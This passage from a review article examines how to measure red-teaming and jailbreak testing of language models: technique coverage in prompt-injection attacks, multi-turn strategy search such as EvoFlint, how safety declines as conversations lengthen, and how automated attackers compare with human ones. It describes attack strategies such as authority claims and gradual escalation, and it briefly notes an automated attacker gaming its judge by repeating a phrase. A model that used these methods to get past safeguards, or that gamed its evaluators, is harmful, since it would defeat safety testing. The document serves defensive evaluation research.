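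Technique coverage = (techniques with at least one successful injection) / 34.

AutoPI writes an injection for each sub-technique and then reworks the ones that fail. Against the model Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques. Another attacker, Climbing the Hill, which was trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios but succeeded with only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI showed the same trade-off between techniques covered and scenarios broken when its search strategy changed. With 529 attempts per scenario, trying every technique broke 42.9% of scenarios, while refining one strong opening attack broke 67.0% but succeeded with only 20 techniques.

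The case for counting techniques is that a model is only as robust as its defence against the technique it handles worst. A test that covers some classes of technique reports the model's lowest survival rate, meaning the share of scenarios it survives, among those classes. That rate can't be lower than the lowest across all classes. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one technique that disguises the source of the text, the model survived in 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

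The counts of 31 against 21 or 22 overstate AutoPI's lead, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique and different attackers combine techniques differently. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and the best rival, PIMiner, averaged 20.4. Using the same catalogue to guide AutoPI's attacks and score them also risks circularity. The researchers had a separate model label each injection with the attacker's identity hidden. They also compared embeddings, which don't depend on the catalogue. Across all scenarios, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one embedding model and beat it on another.

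AutoPI's coverage fell to 9 of 34 techniques against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5. It broke only six scenarios, so the fall reflects the model's resistance rather than less testing. The total of 34 is also provisional, because researchers will catalogue new techniques, and 31 of 34 will then become a smaller share even if the test stays the same.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

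Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for each success. Once the attacker finds a tactic that works, repeating that tactic is the surest way to get more reward, so it tries others less and less, which researchers call mode collapse. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against one defender.

OpenAI's own account confirms this, but only for preliminary experiments. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write that training against a single defending model often led to collapse, and that they countered this by training against many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks found against one model did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign of diverse strategies. It shows that the attacker adapted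 to its opponent, but an attacker could rely on one tactic per model and still miss most of each model's weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues base their claim of strong diversity in the finished GPT-Red's attacks on "qualitative inspection", meaning that people read the attacks. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT‑Red* (2026), also says that stronger defenders force the attacker to find more diverse attacks. The post gives success rates but no coverage figure.

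Collapse can mislead developers who use the attacks for training as well as testing. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that added attacks clustered on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Distance between attacks

An earlier OpenAI study, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), measured diversity as the average distance between attack embeddings, where 0 means that the attacks are practically identical. An attacker trained only to succeed did so 96% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo, but its attacks collapsed to a diversity of 0.02. An attacker without this training had a diversity of 0.24 but succeeded 1% of the time. OpenAI wrote more generally that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce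 novel attacks that don't work.

The plain distance between two attacks' embeddings reflects both their goals and their style, so two attacks that request different crimes in the same format may appear far apart. Beutel and colleagues therefore embed the goals too, subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies along the goal embeddings, and compare what remains. They reward the attacker for keeping this remainder far from that of its most similar earlier attempt. The resulting attacker succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity of 0.14 when goals were included. With the goals removed, its diversity was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the attacker trained only to succeed.

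Attackers can easily inflate distance by adding irrelevant text, so Beutel and colleagues penalised long attacks. They also found that a rival method's attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high diversity by their measures. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of diversity.

An average distance also doesn't show which tactics the attacker never tried, and it can give a higher diversity score to a set with fewer tactics. Suppose a hundred attacks are split evenly between two tactics, with a distance of 0 between attacks that use the same tactic and 0.8 between attacks that use different ones. The average over all pairs is about 0.40. If the hundred attacks are instead spread evenly over ten tactics, each 0.3 from the others, the average is about 0.27.

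### Maps of a behaviour space

A map avoids this problem because it has a fixed number of cells to fill. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) places each prompt on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. One axis measures how indirect the request is, and the other measures how much authority the user claims. A language model scores the prompt on both. Judges then score the reply from 0 to 1 in ten harm categories, and the prompt's severity is the highest of the ten scores.

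The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the most severe prompt found in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored prompt, alters it, sends it to the model and works out which cell it belongs in. The new prompt is stored if that cell is empty, or replaces the existing prompt if that one is less severe. Coverage is the share of the 625 cells that hold a prompt, and the paper's diversity measure is the number of cells with a severity above 0.5. A third measure, the QD-score (for quality and diversity), is the sum of the severities of all filled cells.

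| Model | Cells filled | Cells with a failure | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 370 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 146 | 165.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0 | 213.2 |

Coverage here counts the cells that the search reached, whether or not the model failed there, so GPT-5-Mini has the highest coverage despite having no failures. Its QD-score is also higher than that of GPT-OSS-20B, which failed in 146 cells. A developer can't use the QD-score to measure danger, because many moderate scores can add up to more than a smaller number of severe ones.

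GPT-5-Mini's result of zero also depends on the threshold. Its highest severity was 0.50, equal to the threshold, and its average was 0.47. With a threshold of 0.45, at least 40% of its filled cells would have counted as failures.

Compared with MAP-Elites, the older attack method PAIR filled far more of the cells on GPT-OSS-20B (63%) but found failures in only half as many (73). Testers should therefore report both how many cells they reached and how many contained failures. Neither figure applies to long conversations, because Munshi and colleagues tested only single prompts and both axes describe a prompt.

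### An archive of multi-turn strategies

MAP-Elites is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ from each other instead of one best solution. Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied the idea to single prompts, with a grid of risk categories and attack styles. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, September 2026) extended it to whole conversations.

EvoFlint stores each strategy as a plan with several phases. Each phase has a plain-language objective and a turn limit, but no fixed wording. To test a plan, a model adapts it to a particular harmful goal, and an attacker model improvises the conversation while a judge scores every reply. The same plan can therefore produce different conversations for different goals. Models create new plans by revising an existing plan, combining phases from two plans or writing one from scratch. After each round, another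 model draws lessons from the conversations for use in the next round.

Each plan gets two fitness scores: the share of its trials that end in a policy violation, and the severity of the worst reply in any trial. A plan that draws out a partly harmful reply before the model refuses scores higher on severity than one that gets only refusals, even if neither succeeds. Keeping the scores separate also preserves plans that rarely work but produce very harmful replies when they do.

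The archive is divided into six risk categories, each with room for 15 plans. Admission to a category works as follows:

- EvoFlint embeds a short description of the new plan and finds the plans in the category with the most similar descriptions.
- The plan's novelty is its average distance from these neighbours.
- Its local rank shows how its two fitness scores compare with those of the same neighbours.
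- The plan enters if no stored plan beats it on novelty and local rank together. If the category is then over capacity, the plan with the lowest combined rank leaves.

Competition among similar plans helps keep the archive from filling with near-copies. A moderately successful plan with an unusual approach can stay in the archive because it has few similar rivals, while a tenth near-copy of a successful plan adds little novelty and must compete with the other nine. After five rounds against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans, with 4 to 10 in each category.

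EvoFlint measures novelty from a plan's description, but two plans with different descriptions may lead to much the same conversation. It stops a conversation after three refusals in a row or after ten turns, so the model gives at most ten replies. These rules save money, but they end many of the conversations in which a delayed failure could appear.

### Length, memory and users

None of the measures described here includes conversation length in its denominator. Qiao and colleagues mention turn count and persona as traits that EvoFlint could spread its archive across, but they used only the embedded description in their evaluation. GPT-Red ran multi-turn attacks in some settings, but Wallace and colleagues don't report how its attacks were distributed over conversation lengths. *CompanionSafe* reports failure rates at four lengths, but those rates don't show what share of real-world conversation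 lengths the test reached.

The measures also leave out accumulated state, such as earlier tool results or commitments the model has made. In the measure by Damianakis and Psounis, the benchmark determines where and when an agent encounters an injection, so an attack early in a task would count the same as one after hours of work. No measure has a category for memory carried over from an earlier session. The closest category to user type is language, in the measure by Hu and colleagues, but it doesn't separate an attacker from an ordinary or distressed user. Qiao and colleagues propose searches based on user profiles as future work.

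Full category coverage can hide large gaps. Suppose a test covers six harm categories, ends every conversation at turn 6 and finds at least one failure in each category. Its category coverage is 100%. But each category can be divided further by conversation length (up to turn 6, 7 to 20, 21 to 50, and longer), type of user (hostile, ordinary and vulnerable), and whether the model has memory of earlier sessions, which gives 144 combinations. The test used only hostile users and no memory, so it covered six of them, or about 4%.

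| What the denominator includes | Cells | Cells covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Category and length | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Category, length and user type | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Category, length, user type and memory | 144 | 6 | 4% |

Every row uses the same transcripts. A weakness that first appears at turn 14 would not change any of the four scores, but the lower three would at least show that the test had not covered that range.

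Detailed denominators require many test conversations. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate in one cell at 1% takes about 300 independent conversations without a failure, so 144 cells would need about 43,000. Developers will have to merge some cells and leave others out, preferably based on how people use the model and how serious a failure in each cell would be. A team that chooses its cells after testing can always report 100% coverage, so developers should choose them beforehand.

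### Claims that a coverage score can support

If people have checked the failures, a coverage score that counts them proves that the model has at least one failure in every covered cell. Researchers can also use the score to compare two attackers on the same model, provided the attackers have equal budgets and their failures are labelled the same way, or to compare two models facing the same attacker. Scores based on different lists of harms or techniques are not comparable, because covering six of six broad harms may take less work than covering 31 of 34 techniques.

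The score doesn't measure how common a failure is, because one success fills a cell whether it took ten attempts or ten thousand. It also can't replace a Good–Turing estimate.

An empty cell, where no attack succeeded, is easy to misread. EvoFlint found no successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the chemical and biological category. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's safeguards, but they also say that their budget limited the search and that more rounds might find a successful attack. Their result therefore shows only that none of the plans EvoFlint tried worked in conversations of at most ten replies.

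Testers can make a cell with no failures informative by publishing how many conversations they ran in it, how long those conversations were and what kind of user they simulated. Another team can check a claim such as "no failures in 300 conversations of at least 40 turns with distressed users", and a developer can use it to bound the failure rate for that kind of conversation. A claim of "100% coverage of harm categories" doesn't provide such a bound.

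## Experiments on conversation length

Salmani and Lewis tested how safety changes as a conversation grows by having one copy of each model, which they call the shadow user, repeatedly press another copy for something harmful. Because both sides used the same model, neither had a more capable one.

The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google, three small models with public weights. The two goals were to elicit medical advice that should come from a professional, such as drug doses, and dangerous information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, labelled every reply.

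Salmani and Lewis call a message's position in the conversation its depth. The opening request is at depth 0 and the model replies at odd depths, so depth 11 is the model's 6th reply and depth 101 is its 51st. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Goal | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
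| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the safe share fell by 47 percentage points between the 1st and 6th replies (about 9 points per reply) and by another 19 points between the 6th and the 51st (about 0.4 points per reply). The figures for the 6th and 51st replies come from separate experiments, but Salmani and Lewis report that the results agree at the conversation depths both experiments covered.

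### The branching tree

In the shorter experiment, the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the shadow user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on down to depth 11. This produced a tree with 2,048 (2¹¹) complete paths. Salmani and Lewis built ten such trees for each model and goal, each with a different random seed. They call the method exhaustive because they scored every reply in the tree.

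The tree still samples only two of the enormous number of answers a model could give at each point. If the model gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time at some point, both sampled answers will be safe about 96% of the time. The tree can therefore estimate the average share of safe answers at each depth, but it can't rule out an unsafe path.

The paths also overlap. In each tree, all 2,048 replies at depth 11 descend from the same two opening replies, so they amount to far fewer than 2,048 independent trials. Ten trees contain only 20 opening replies for each model and goal. Even if all 20 are safe, for a first-reply score of 100%, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

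The tree doubles at every level and would have more than 10³⁰ messages at depth 101, so Salmani and Lewis followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and goal in the longer experiment. With that many conversations, chance variation is a minor concern in the figures for the 51st reply.

### When the first failure happens

A falling share of safe replies doesn't show when each conversation first produced an unsafe one. Suppose the first reply is always safe, and after that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one 15% of the time and an unsafe reply by a safe one 9% of the time. The safe share is then 53% at the 6th reply and 38% at the 51st, close to the results for GPT-OSS-20B on the weapons goal.

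In this example, the risk of a first failure doesn't grow after the second reply. About 56% of conversations have failed by the 6th reply and 95% by the 20th. Testing beyond the 20th reply would find few first failures and would mostly show that earlier failures persist. The example doesn't fit all of Salmani and Lewis's observations, because its safe share levels off after about 15 replies, whereas they describe a further fall near the end of some conversations. They recommend looking at the time to the first unsafe reply, but their tables don't report it.

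*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for models that accept images, uses a measure that does capture this, the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics. It estimates the chance that a conversation is still free of failures at a given length. To do this, it takes the share of so-far-safe conversations that stay safe at each turn up to that length and multiplies those shares together. It can also include conversations that ended early for reasons unrelated to risk, counting them only up to the point where they stopped.

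Without such a method, a test's stopping rule can create a false relationship between length and safety. *PsychoPass* (2026) analyses 7,525 attacks by Crescendo, a technique that starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Each attack stopped when it succeeded or after eight turns, by the paper's count. About 70% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every unsuccessful attack ran to eight. The longest conversations were therefore mostly safe, and a reader might conclude that length protects the model. But some of the unsuccessful attacks might have succeeded on a ninth turn.

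### Length, pressure and history

Salmani and Lewis offer some evidence that the model was reacting to more than the latest message. They also ran the classifier on the shadow user's messages, and the share of safe ones generally rose as conversations went on. After depth 30 to 40, that share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation, while the assistant's share of safe replies was lower and still falling. If the model responded only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer as the user's messages did.

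They caution that a message can look harmless and still serve a harmful goal. "And what comes next?" is innocent by itself, but after half a set of weapon instructions it is a request for the other half. An unsafe answer to it would depend on context, but wouldn't prove that the model's resistance had weakened. The model might have answered just as badly if the same exchange had happened at the start of the conversation.

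As a conversation grows, the context gets longer while the user's requests and the model's concessions accumulate. Salmani and Lewis therefore attribute the decline to sustained persistence and don't claim that length alone caused it. *SaFeR-Steer* describes a similar problem in its own tests, where attacks also became stronger and better hidden in later turns.

Salmani and Lewis measured the share of safe replies at each depth, not the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, so the larger number of replies in longer conversations can't by itself explain the decline.

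A change in the classifier's behaviour could explain part of it. Llama Guard 4 was the only judge, and nobody checked its labels by hand. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that increasingly hostile content may influence a judge that reads the whole conversation. If so, the judge could flag a reply at depth 90 that it would have passed at depth 3. They mention comparing labels made with and without the full context, but give no results.

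To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could test length by putting the same harmful request after 5, 20 and 50 exchanges of harmless conversation. To test the effect of earlier concessions, they could keep the length fixed and replace the model's unsafe replies with refusals. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tests factual accuracy in a similar way, using true-or-false questions in conversations that vary in length and structure. It calls existing evidence on the effect of length "scant".

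The cause of a delayed failure determines which shortcuts testers can take. If the model fails because of its own earlier concessions, testers can write one into the context instead of running fifty turns to get it. If it fails because the conversation is long, they can fill the context with old conversations. If neither has much effect without a persistent user, they need a better adversary. A developer who only wants to know whether the failure exists can ignore the cause and run the long conversation.

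### One request at several lengths

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, varied the length of the conversation while keeping the underlying request the same. They started with 2,000 harmful requests, each paired with an image, and had other models write dialogues of two, four, six and eight exchanges around each one. They tested 17 models that accept images and had GPT-4o-mini label the replies. Attack success rate here means the share of requests that produced an unsafe reply at a given length.

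| Length | Average attack success rate across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 19% |
| 2 exchanges | 33% |
| 4 exchanges | 44% |
| 6 exchanges | 45% |
| 8 exchanges | 49% |

The rate rose most with the first extra exchange. It barely changed between four and six exchanges, and fell slightly for five of the models, but at eight exchanges it reached its highest value for all 17. Someone who had stopped testing at six could reasonably have concluded that the risk had levelled off.

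The design doesn't isolate length completely. Longer dialogues leave more room for techniques such as role play or planted examples of a compliant assistant. Zhu and colleagues also reworked dialogues that contained refusals, because a refusal in the context could prompt the model to follow its safety rules. The models therefore responded to a history of cooperation they might not have produced themselves. On a sample of 150 replies from each model, the judge's labels matched human labels 89% of the time.

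Attacks that asked for satirical content, however, succeeded less often in dialogues than as single prompts. Zhu and colleagues link this to models refusing once they detect bias or discrimination. A request could also succeed in dialogues of two and eight exchanges but fail in those of four and six. The models ran at the setting that minimises randomness, so the difference probably comes from the dialogues themselves. Testing only the longest dialogues would therefore miss failures that occur only in shorter ones.

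Zhu and colleagues combine their results into a Safety Index from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer. The index penalises early failures heavily and late ones hardly at all, because the weight given to each conversation length shrinks exponentially as length increases. It also penalises inconsistent behaviour, but only from the first failure onwards. A model that was safe on every request up to six exchanges and unsafe on every request at eight would still score above 0.98. The index is therefore a poor measure of delayed failures, and the separate rates are more useful for finding them.

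### Single prompts and conversations in closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks for Cisco, a technology company that sells AI security products. According to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025), Cisco used its own AI Defense tool in an earlier study of open-weight models, where multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. The closed models showed a less uniform pattern.

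| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest failure rate of the 15 models on single prompts and the lowest in conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off had almost the same single-prompt rate as Nova 2 Lite but the highest multi-turn rate. A company comparing these two models only on single prompts would have seen no meaningful difference. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so results from one configuration may be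 a poor guide to another.

The single prompts and the multi-turn attacks were different sets of tests, so these reversals don't show that conversation makes the Nova models safer, nor does Gemini's result show that length makes it less safe. Cisco's researchers chose the single prompts partly for their high success rates, and many used tricks such as impersonation or paraphrase. The Nova models may simply be weak against those tricks. To measure the effect of conversation itself, Conley and Chang would have needed to pursue the same goals in both settings.

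Conley and Chang say they recorded turn depth but don't report success rates by number of turns, so their figures can't help a developer choose between a ten-turn test and a hundred-turn one. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every attack as independent even though each conversation contains 4.8 attacks on average.

Cisco has a commercial interest in finding that models need more protection, especially since the tests left out the filters that companies add to deployed products. The rates may still be correct, but the way the attacks were labelled deserves more scrutiny. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing test data without rechecking them, and don't say how many of them people reviewed.

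### Lengths in developers' reports

Developers now report multi-turn results, but often leave out conversation length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which attackers read the model's answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. It reports how often the model withstands all n attempts, which is a demanding measure of resistance to retries.

However, extra attempts can't make up for too few turns in each conversation. The section on these tests gives no turn count, although OpenAI says elsewhere in the card that Astra is more robust than its predecessor "across longer trajectories". Anthropic summarises Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8, but the summary doesn't include a conversation length. Readers can use these results to compare models under the same test, but can't tell how far into a conversation they apply.

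### Choosing a test length

The experiments support testing beyond a single reply even when the budget is small. In Salmani and Lewis's results, most of the decline occurred by the sixth reply, and in *SafeMT* the attack success rate rose sharply at two exchanges. A test of only six replies would have exposed much of the weakness found in both experiments.

The computation needed for a test grows quickly with conversation length. A model normally processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so if all messages are equally long, it processes about 72 times as much text in a conversation with 51 replies as in one with six. Developers can limit this by saving earlier computations, or by running many short conversations and a smaller random sample of long ones. They should set each conversation's maximum length before it starts and keep some running after the first failure, so that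 the outcome doesn't determine the length.

The maximum length of test conversations should reflect how people use the product. A developer can check how long real conversations run, test up to the longest lengths that are reasonably common, and add longer tests for uses where a late failure would be especially harmful. Test reports should give the amount of text in the context as well as the number of turns, because a single turn can add a lot of text. Zhu and colleagues capped their inputs at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, which an agent can exceed by opening one document.

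None of the experiments identifies a length after which testing can safely stop. In both *SafeMT* and Salmani and Lewis's experiment, every model's measured rate of unsafe replies was highest at the greatest length tested, and the Cisco study doesn't break its results down by length. A plateau can also be temporary. In *SafeMT*, the rate levelled off between four and six exchanges and then rose again. Even if the rate stayed flat for fifty replies, that result would apply only to the goals and the kind of user in that test.

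## Scripted, model-driven and human attackers compared

A test can run long enough and still miss a failure because its attacker lacks the skill to trigger it. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures, so testers can't directly measure how many an attacker misses. But they can run two attackers against the same model, with the same goals and the same judge. If only one attacker succeeds on a goal, the other has missed a real failure.

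Suppose attacker A succeeds on a share a of the goals and attacker B on a larger share b. Their successes can overlap on at most a share a, so A has false negatives on at least b − a of the goals and missed at least (b − a)/b of the failures found by either attacker. If A succeeds on 40% of the goals and B on 60%, A missed failures on at least 20% of the goals, or at least a third of the known failures. A may have missed far more, because the two may have succeeded on mostly different goals and both may have missed some failures. The totals set no minimum on B's misses, since B may have succeeded on every goal that A did.

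The argument holds only with a fixed list of goals. If attackers choose their own goals, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, and the attacker with the higher rate may just have repeated one success many times.

### Two automated attackers on the same goals

Qiao and colleagues compared EvoFlint, their evolutionary search for multi-turn strategies, with six published attackers on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The strongest of the six was X-Teaming, which plans a new multi-turn attack for each request. ASR here is the share of requests for which the judge, GPT-4o, gave a reply the top compliance score.

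| Model | EvoFlint | X-Teaming | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 62.3% | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 76.1% | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7% | 17.4% | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 20.2% | 15.6 |
| Mean | 72.1% | 44.0% | 28.1 |

At face value, X-Teaming missed at least 39% of the failures that the two systems found, or 28 percentage points on average. On GPT-5.4 it missed at least 71%. The X-Teaming paper had reported success rates above 96% on the leading models of its time. A developer who kept using X-Teaming could have taken its 17% success rate on GPT-5.4 as a sign that the model was fairly safe, even though another attacker could find more than three times as many failures.

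The Claude result is weaker than it looks because X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 requests when the researchers stopped the evaluation. It succeeded on 19 of those, while EvoFlint succeeded on 57 of all 159. All 57 could be among the 65 requests that X-Teaming never finished, so these totals don't prove that EvoFlint succeeded on any request where X-Teaming finished and failed. On GPT-5.4, X-Teaming finished 155 requests and succeeded on 27. EvoFlint must have succeeded on at least 91 of the same 155, so there were still at least 64 requests (41%) on which EvoFlint succeeded and X-Teaming failed. Without Claude, the average gap is about 32 points.

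The other five systems averaged below 30%, but they ran against a different Qwen model. On the three models that every system attacked, they averaged between 2% and 29%, at least 35 percentage points below EvoFlint's 65%.

EvoFlint also had more chances to learn about each model. It ran five rounds with six risk categories, 15 candidate plans per category and three trials per plan, for a total of 1,350 trial conversations, while the other systems ran with their default settings. The bound still holds, because a failure that an attacker misses for lack of attempts is still a false negative. The unequal budgets matter more for choosing a method, since X-Teaming might close some of the gap with a larger budget. EvoFlint's lead was 18 points on Qwen3-32B and 16 on Claude, so Qiao and colleagues overstate it when they claim at least 28 points on every model.

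Judge errors could shrink or widen the measured gap. If the judge errs at the same rates on both attackers' conversations, the measured gap is smaller than the true one, because missed failures and false alarms both pull the two rates together. But EvoFlint chose its strategies using scores from the same judge that produced the final results, so it may have kept some plans because the judge scored them too highly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case, in which an automated attacker learned to get a high score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing meaningful about the defence. Still, the bound on GPT-5.4 would disappear only if at least 64 of EvoFlint's 95 recorded successes were false. Qiao and colleagues didn't test whether a different judge would change the results.

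### Fixed scripts and adaptive attackers

Scripts are best for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a model has lost something the old version did well. Suppose a set of 500 scripts produces 40 failures on the old version and 40 on the new one. Comparing the results script by script may show that the new version fixed 15 failures and introduced 15 others. An adaptive attacker makes this comparison harder because its behaviour changes between runs, so it may succeed on a goal today and fail tomorrow even if the model hasn't changed.

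This repeatability greatly limits the failures a script can find. Nasr and colleagues measured the effect by running a fixed attack and an adaptive one against the same models on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark for agents that handle email, calendars and similar tools. The fixed attack used one template throughout. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the injected text after seeing how the agent responded and how a second model scored the attempt, for up to 800 attempts per scenario.

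| Model and defence | Fixed template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, no added defence | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

The template never succeeded against 12 of the 32 combinations of model and defence, but the search succeeded in 47% to 89% of scenarios for those same 12. The template's results also didn't distinguish MELON from PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the search succeeded considerably more often against MELON.

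The result for MetaSecAlign shows how a low score on a script can mislead. Its developers trained a Llama model to resist attacks that use templates, so a template mainly tests whether that training worked and provides little evidence about attacks the training didn't include. Any published script can lose its value as a test once developers train on it or on similar material.

Adaptive search doesn't need a huge number of attempts to do better. Across the 32 combinations, the median number of attempts before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded. The search usually made little progress after 100 to 200 attempts.

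These experiments used prompt injection, and the attacker adapted between attempts rather than between messages, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a conversation. The EvoFlint comparison includes a chat attack with a similar weakness, Flip, which sends each request in a single message, always with the same kind of disguise. Flip succeeded on 62.9% of requests to GPT-4o, slightly more than X-Teaming, but on only 4.4% of requests to GPT-5.4 and none to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

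Developers can combine the two approaches by letting an adaptive attacker look for failures and saving its successful conversations as scripts. If a later version of the model passes one of these scripts, the developer knows only that this sequence of messages no longer works. Even that conclusion is uncertain for a long script, because the later messages may not fit the new model's replies.

### People against single-turn programs

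The best-known evidence on human attackers comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). Experienced red teamers pursued 240 HarmBench requests in a chat window against versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first person succeeded only partly, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o also classified the result as harmful.

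Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the same requests and counted the requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

| Defence | People | Six programs combined | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

The six programs together missed at least 43 percentage points on RR, 65 on LAT and 20 on DERTA. People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against a fourth defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported no successes by comparable automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they took the automated results from the developers' paper and the set-ups may have differed.

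Automated results were also a poor guide to how the defences would rank against people. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against automated attacks, but people succeeded far more often against LAT than against RR.

However, people in the experiment could hold a conversation, while every program had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. People might have managed some of these in one message, but the figure suggests that conversation accounted for much of their advantage. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, the automated multi-turn attack closest to their set-up, because its code wasn't available. The study therefore shows that single-turn programs missed many failures, but it doesn't show that people would beat a multi-turn program.

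Other conditions were unequal too. Two of the programs could use the model's internal calculations, which people couldn't see. People could choose between three settings for the randomness of the replies, and up to three people could make fresh attempts at the same request. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more. Human attacks were checked more strictly, since GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those that human reviewers had approved, so the human success rates are probably somewhat low.

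### How much attackers overlap

In the tests on DERTA by Li and colleagues, the best program succeeded on 35.0% of requests and all six together on 68.3%, so the best one missed about half of what the group found. The combined rate would have been 35% if all six had succeeded on the same requests, and about 86% if their successes had been statistically independent. Requests that were easy for one program tended to be easy for others, but several programs still found failures that the others missed. Some of the gain from combining programs may be luck, because even a single program might find more in six runs than in one.

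If testers publish which goals each attacker succeeded on, others can estimate how many failures all the attackers missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose attacker A finds 60 failures, attacker B finds 40, and 30 of them are the same. B found half of A's failures. If B also found half of all the failures that exist, there are 80 in total. Together the attackers found 70, so they would have missed 10. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two attackers' counts divided by the overlap.

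This estimate assumes that B is as likely to find a failure that A missed as one that A found. But some failures are easy for any attacker to find, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither attacker could reach.

### A competition with prizes

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with automated attacks and human attackers. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. To collect the human attacks, the researchers ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

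The automated search and the competition had 29 scenarios in common, each with a particular model and defence. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%). The search therefore missed nine failures that people found, and it added no new ones.

But this compares up to several hundred people per scenario with a single run of the search, which made at most 800 attempts and never started over. Nasr and colleagues believe several independent runs would have done considerably better, because the search's results varied a lot between runs. For example, if a new run had a 20% chance of success in each of the nine missed scenarios, ten runs on each would succeed in about eight of them.

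The search compared much more favorably with individual participants. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best had a 75% success rate and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because their effort varied from scenario to scenario.

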